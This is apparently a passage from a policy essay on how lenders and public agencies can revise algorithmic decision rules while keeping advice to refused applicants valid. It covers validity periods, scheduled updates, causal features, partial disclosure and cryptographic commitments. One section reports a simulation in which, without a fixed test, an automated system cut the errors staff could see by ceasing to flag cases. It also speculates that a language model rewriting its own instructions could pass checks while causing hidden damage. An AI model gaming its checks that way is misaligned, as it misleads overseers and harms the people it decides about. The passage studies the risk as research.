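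Human approval does little if the person signs without reviewing the decision. Courts have sometimes relied on it without much evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses two American cases in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them. Judges may not use that discretion in practice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may accept an algorithm's recommendations uncritically, and Caputo suggests monitoring how often officials override them.

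Updates should be easier to supervise than individual decisions. If the fund handles 10,000 applications a quarter and an official spends five minutes checking each, that takes about 830 hours, and five minutes is hardly enough time to find a reason to disagree with a model. Two analysts working full time on the quarterly update for a week would take about 80 hours. They could see which applicants the new version would treat differently and ask the fund's managers to defend the change.

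## Ways to keep some criteria fixed and revise the rest

Careful review of an update can catch mistakes, but it doesn't help the applicant who saved €8,000 because of her June notice and then faced a different rule in September. To protect people like her, the hypothetical lender has to keep something fixed. It could keep the old rule for a limited time, change rules only on set dates, or hold constant the reasons it considers or the test every update must pass.

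### Honouring old advice for a limited time

A lender can add a validity period to its notice: "Apply again within a year with €8,000 in savings and two years in your job, and we will approve you." The lender then applies the old rule to anyone who meets those terms in time. Wachter and colleagues suggested that organisations could make such commitments by contract, and Ferrario and Loi (2020) considered possible terms in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*.

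American lenders already make a similar promise when they search credit records for people to send offers to. Ballard Spahr's *What Every Financial Institution Should Know Before Making Firm Offers of Credit* (2017) quotes the legal definition, under which the lender must honour the offer if the person meets the criteria used to select her. According to the CFPB's *What is a prescreened credit card offer?*, the lender may check that she still meets those criteria and any others it had in place when it made the offer, such as sufficient income. So lenders can store old criteria and apply them later. But the law doesn't set the terms of the credit, so a guarantee to refused applicants should state the amount and the interest rate, or the lender could honour it with a much worse loan.

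The cost of a guarantee depends on the default rate among applicants whom only the old rule would approve. Suppose the lender earns €300 on each loan that is repaid and loses €3,000 on each default, so it breaks even when about 9% of borrowers default. In one year, 300 refused applicants follow the lender's advice and reapply, and the new rule would refuse 100 of them. If the two rules are equally accurate and only 5% of those 100 default, the lender makes €13,500 by honoring the guarantee. If 12% default, it loses €9,600, which is less than €1 per loan if it makes 10,000 loans a year. In a severe recession the default rate might reach 30%, and the lender would lose €69,000 on those 100 loans. It would probably also have far more than 100 such guarantees to honor.

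Ferrario and Loi think a bank that kept every promise in a downturn could collapse. They propose that the bank announce exceptions in advance, for example for when a published economic index falls by more than a stated amount. It could also promise to honour 90% of its advice in normal times and 70% in certain bad conditions. A percentage is less useful to an individual, who can't tell whether the bank will honour the advice she received, and the bank would need a way to choose whose advice to honour that outsiders could audit.

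They also suggest adding the promised cases to the training data with the promised outcome, so that the new model learns to approve them. This would mix promises with evidence, because nobody has seen those people repay. The lender could avoid this by storing its promises separately and checking them before it applies the new model.

The guarantee period has to be long enough for people to follow the advice. Someone who can save €200 a month needs ten months to save €2,000, so a three-month guarantee would not help her. Her circumstances may also change while she saves. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated people whose features followed a trend and found that advice failed more often as the trend grew stronger, even though the decision rule stayed the same. If rents rise, an applicant may put aside another €2,000 and still have less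 than €8,000 when she reapplies. The notice should therefore state the total she must have when she reapplies, not the amount to add.

A year-long promise also gives people a year to fake meeting its conditions. The lender can reduce this risk by requiring a year of bank statements from the start.

### Changing the rule on announced dates

A validity period protects only people whom the lender has already refused. Someone saving for a first application has no notice to rely on, but she could plan if the lender changed its rule only on 1 January and published the new rule the previous October.

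The lender then has to decide how often to make changes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds up the cost of a model's errors and the cost of each retraining, and looks for the schedule with the lowest total. Suppose an ageing rule costs the lender an extra €500 in its first month, €1,000 in its second and so on, and each revision costs €18,000 for data, testing and notices. If the lender revises the rule every n months, its average monthly cost in euros is

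250(n + 1) + 18,000/n.

Quarterly revisions cost €7,000 a month. Revising every eight or nine months is cheapest, at €4,500, and revising once a year costs €4,750. For an extra €250 a month, the lender could keep the rule fixed for a full year. The formula leaves out what applicants lose when the rule changes, which is a reason to prefer the longer interval. It also assumes steady drift, so the lender would still need an exception for emergencies.

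Announcing a stricter rule may cause a rush of applications from people who expect to fail under it, and some of them will be bad risks. Fixed dates also treat refused applicants unequally, because someone refused in December has only a few weeks to act on the advice she received. The lender could solve the unequal treatment by giving everyone a validity period that starts on the day of the refusal.

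### Keeping the reasons and limiting the changes

The lender could promise to count only employment and savings, and never to let more of either lower a score. Advice to save more would then always point in the right direction. But the September rule would have been consistent with this promise too, and the lender still refused the applicant. For advice about amounts to stay valid, the lender also has to limit how much its decisions can change.

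An organization could, for example, test each new version on recent applicants and reject any version that refuses more than 2% of the people the old rule would have approved. Some researchers focus on "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) warns that a model forced to match its predecessor too closely can't learn from new data. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports more encouraging results from image recognition, where a setting that weighed new errors against corrections limited negative flips without reducing the final accuracy.

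A lender can't count negative flips until it knows who repaid, but it can count changed decisions immediately and may be able to avoid some of them without losing accuracy. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) use disagreement among nearly equally accurate models to estimate how many predictions an update might reverse. If several candidates predict defaults equally well, the lender can choose the one that refuses the fewest people the old rule would have approved.

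The kind of change the lender limits matters. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained neural networks on four datasets, one of them about home-equity credit, and generated advice with eight methods. They then changed the networks in eight ways and checked whether the advice still worked. Small random changes to a network's parameters altered 0.95% of its predictions on average, while retraining it on a random resample of the data altered 4.9%. On breast-cancer data, advice from a method designed for small parameter changes still worked after 94% of those changes, but after only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. A lender that relied on this method would have to keep its updates very small.

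Another approach is to advise people to aim well past the cut-off, as a method called RobX does. Its advice stayed valid at least 99.4% of the time under every kind of change tested, but it also required people to make the largest changes. On the credit data, its stricter setting required changes about 43% larger than its other setting and was no more reliable.

The lender can make its explanations more durable by changing how it trains the model. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) found that smoother neural networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights gave explanations that changed less after retraining, with little loss of accuracy.

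### Counting what causes the outcome

Some features help cause loan repayment, while others are only correlated with it. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of income, which may help people repay, and education, which may only reflect a background that makes repayment more likely. If a lender uses only causal features, people who adapt to the rule also become more likely to repay, so the lender has less need to revise it.

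The strongest result covers a special case. Suppose everyone with €10,000 in savings repays and everyone with less than €4,000 defaults. In between, repayment depends on family support, which the lender can't see. The lender sets its cut-off at €10,000. If everyone in the middle group is able and willing to save up to €6,000 more, they all reach the cut-off and repay. People who started with less than €4,000 and can't reach it would have defaulted, so the lender is right to refuse them. The lender therefore makes no mistakes, even if people later become willing to save more. But some people in the middle group would have repaid without the extra savings they needed to qualify.

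This requires hidden influences to matter only within a limited range, and everyone in that range must be able to leave it. If family support matters at every level of savings, some errors remain. Góis and colleagues prove that the loss of the best causal model fitted to past data then stays within a fixed bound, however much people adapt. A model that also uses features such as education has no such bound because people can change those features without becoming more likely to repay. The bound concerns the worst case, and in an ordinary year the causal model may be less accurate than the other because it ignores useful information.

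When a lender starts to account for how applicants react to its criteria, applicants may lose at first because it approves fewer of them. They can gain later if defaulting harms them too. Suppose the change leads 20 people who would have gamed the criteria and defaulted to improve and repay instead. The lender also stops approving 10 people who would have defaulted and 5 who would have repaid. If a loan is worth €120 to an applicant and applicants spend €600 more on effort in total, they lose 15 × €120 + €600 = €2,400 and avoid 30 defaults. As a group, they gain if a default costs a borrower more than €80. The 5 people who would have repaid but lost their loans are worse off whatever a default costs.

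In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best rule no longer included the non-causal feature once people could adapt far enough. When people adapted more than the designers had expected, a rule that used this feature made more errors, while the causal rule remained accurate. One test used real data for the observed features, but the researchers did not observe real applicants adapting.

A lender could instead keep non-causal features in its model but advise applicants to change only causes of the outcome. In the experiments described earlier, this kind of advice remained valid after retraining. But König and colleagues show that without further assumptions, it is guaranteed to remain valid only if the model also ignores effects of the outcome, such as the GitHub activity of skilled programmers. Dropping those features can greatly reduce accuracy.

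Retraining may also find something stable without anyone identifying the causes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. He proves that retraining converges on the direction of that part, even if the model's influence on the outcome is much stronger, provided that suitable regularisation limits the size of the model's weights. This could reassure a lender that its rule will stabilise, but it doesn't help applicants decide what to do, because the stable part may be something they can't change.

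### Giving true reasons without the exact boundary

If the lender worries about gaming, it can tell applicants what counts without revealing the cut-off. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes publishing examples of past decisions but leaving out those near the cut-off. Applicants who could get approved by faking a small change then can't tell whether that change would be enough.

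Suppose again that a loan is worth €120 to an applicant and that she can fake points for €8 each. The lender publishes one refusal at 50 points and one approval at 70, and applicants think the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in between. Each extra point raises the chance of approval by 1/20, which is worth €6, less than the €8 it costs to fake. If the published cases had scored 55 and 65, each point in that range would be worth €12, and people near 55 would fake their savings. At these costs, the published cases have to be at least 15 points apart to prevent this.

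The same uncertainty discourages honest applicants, who can't tell whether €2,000 more in savings would be enough. It also may not last, because if people who scored 58 and 61 compare their results, they reduce the range to three points. The lender also reveals the boundary if it tells a refused applicant that €8,000 would have been enough. Yan and Zhang prove that removing more examples makes people less certain for an idealised set of linear models, but they also found exceptions.

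In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues consider an organisation that names several possible rules, including the true one. In one example, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. People will raise their scores by up to 1 for certain approval, but by only 0.1 for an extra 10% chance of it. If the organisation announces its cut-off of 2, everyone with at least 1 raises their score to 2, and 45% of decisions are wrong. If it instead says the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 is nine times as likely, unqualified people go no higher than 1.8, because reaching 2 would take a further rise of more than 0.1. Qualified people go on to 2, so every decision is correct.

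This works only because most people believe something false, and the organisation knows it. Unqualified applicants spend money to reach the 1.8 cut-off and get nothing, so they would probably stop believing in it after the first round. Cohen and colleagues also assume that all adaptation is gaming. If some applicants were really improving, the organisation would be encouraging them to stop just short of approval.

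Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) cites earlier work in which full disclosure helped the decision-maker, and proposes choosing the rule and the amount of ambiguity together. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. The upper limit on the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes can then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weights. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10.

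Partial disclosure may also be unfair. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines how gaps between groups change with the amount of information released. Cohen and colleagues cite work in which some groups could see more past decisions than others, which led to unfair results. An applicant whose relatives have borrowed from the lender may have a good idea of the cut-off even if the lender keeps it secret.

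### Proving that everyone faced the same version

A lender that keeps its rule secret can still prove that it used the same rule for everyone. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the rule and a random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that the string must reveal nothing about the rule, and that the lender must be unable in practice to find a different rule that produces the same string. If the rule is a simple points table, leaving out the random number would let anyone compute the string for every plausible set of weights and look for a match.

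With each decision, the lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives the stated result for the applicant's data, without revealing the rule. *FairProof* (2024) combines commitments and proofs so customers can check that a company uses the same hidden neural network for every prediction. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) also uses commitments to stop a company from altering its records of past queries before an audit.

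This does not make decisions less accurate, but it takes extra computing. The lender can still revise its rule by publishing a new commitment. If the lender enters each commitment in a dated public register, an applicant with a validity period can confirm that the lender judged her by the June version of the rule.

The proofs don't show that the rule is good or that the data are true. They would not have exposed the Colombian officials who falsified people's answers. An audit can also be too easy to pass. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a procedure in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could choose one that does well on those cases and badly on others.

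### Fixing the test that every update must pass

An organisation can fix the list of permitted changes and the test for accepting them, rather than the rule itself. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) tested this design in a simulated credit pipeline where AI agents check applicants and draft decisions. The system may change the agents' instructions and checks, but not the weights of the underlying language models.

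The simulated task was to decide which compliance alerts to flag. At first, the system flagged an alert if it was of a relevant type, such as an official listing or bad press, and the owner concerned held at least 25% of the company. A regulator then reinterpreted the rule by raising the 25% threshold, removing some types of alert, or requiring the stake to be calculated through a chain of companies. The system could adjust the threshold or the list of types, or switch to another check from a fixed library. To pass the test, a change had to produce a statistically significant reduction in errors on past cases and make no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong.

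Over 90 runs, the system proposed 7,449 changes, and 144 passed the test. None of those increased errors on a reserved set of cases. In comparison runs without the test, the system accepted any change that reduced the errors staff could see. It made 309 harmful changes, and by the end of 49 of the 90 runs it was missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the others, so they saw the false alarms but few of the misses, and the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging cases. A similar system at a lender would probably make its rule too strict, because a lender learns which loans default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

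The test worked only after someone had relabeled the past cases to match the regulator's new interpretation. When the cases kept their old labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times. People therefore still have to decide what counts as a right answer before the system can look for a way to produce it.

The limit on new errors also blocked some good changes. In the most demanding version of the ownership task, the system found the right rule in only five of ten runs. Raising the limit from 0.5% to 1% let it succeed in all ten, with no harmful changes. Akhtyamov also compared the system with an engineer who was assumed to install the correct rule after 2,000 cases. After a medium-sized change in the threshold, the system made 82 more errors than an immediate correction would have, compared with 295 for the engineer. In the most demanding version of the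 ownership task, the engineer made 408 extra errors and the system made 500.

The experiment tested the admission rule more than it tested AI agents. All the data were synthetic, and a simple program, rather than a language model, proposed the changes. The library always contained the right check. The reserved cases came from the same stream as the test cases, so it is unsurprising that no admitted change did harm on them. A language model that could rewrite its instructions freely might find changes that pass the test but cause damage elsewhere. However, a fixed list and a fixed test are easy to describe in advance, which could help a provider show that its updates are planned changes under the EU AI Act.

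### Which designs suit which decisions

The best combination depends on how quickly conditions change, how much people game the rule, how much harm a wrong refusal does, and how soon anyone learns the outcome. The ratings below are rough, and individual systems will differ.

| Setting | Speed of drift | Gaming | Harm of a wrong refusal | Delay before outcomes are known | Most suitable designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
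| Credit | Moderate, with sudden changes in recessions | Moderate | Serious, though another lender may approve | Up to two years or more | Validity periods, announced dates, verified causes |
| Welfare eligibility | Mostly slow | Strong near a known cut-off | Severe, with no other provider | Often no later outcome to check | Announced dates, fixed reasons, committed versions |
| Fraud and spam filtering | Fast | Very strong | Often small, but severe for a blocked account | Minutes to months | Frequent updates under a fixed test, partial disclosure |
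| Medical risk scores | Moderate, with sudden changes | Weak among patients | Possibly fatal | Days to months, and treatment can hide the outcome | Fixed tests, limits on changes, announced updates |

Credit applicants need months to follow advice, and lenders need years to learn whether a rule was right, so a lender loses little by keeping its rule for a year. A validity period with an exception for recessions therefore suits credit well. Investors might object to loans that do not meet the current model's criteria, and other borrowers might object to paying for them through higher interest. A rule that counts only verified causes would also disappoint reliable people with few savings, because the lender would ignore other evidence in their favour.

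Advice makes less sense in welfare, because a notice that says "you would have qualified with €3,000 less in savings" encourages people to spend their money. Keeping the reasons fixed and announcing changes well ahead is more useful, because families who will lose a benefit can prepare. Committed versions would help them check that the agency used the same formula for everyone, provided someone also checks the records. Partial disclosure is poorly suited to places where the officials who keep the records falsify them, as in Colombia. Finance ministries would probably object to openness, as Colombia's planning department did. People whose circumstances worsen just after a yearly revision could also object to waiting for the next one.

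A spam filter fixed for a validity period would give spammers a guaranteed way through until the period ended. The filter needs frequent updates, and outcomes often arrive quickly enough to test each update. Users notice spam that gets through more readily than honest messages that get blocked, so the test should include a random sample of blocked messages. Honest sellers would object to vague reasons for a decision, with good cause if the filter closes their account. They need a person who can see the full reason and reverse the decision.

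Patients rarely change their features to get a better risk score, so a hospital has little reason to hide its rule or limit its model to the causes of illness. Symptoms and blood test results are often effects of an illness, and leaving them out would remove some of the model's best evidence. A fixed test for each update, with separate limits for groups such as elderly patients, protects people better than a promise to keep the old version. Announcing update dates in advance gives doctors time to learn what has changed. This can delay improvements, and some patients would do better with an earlier update, so a hospital can shorten the wait for urgent corrections. It shouldn't offer validity periods, because a patient gains nothing from being assessed by last year's model if this year's is better.
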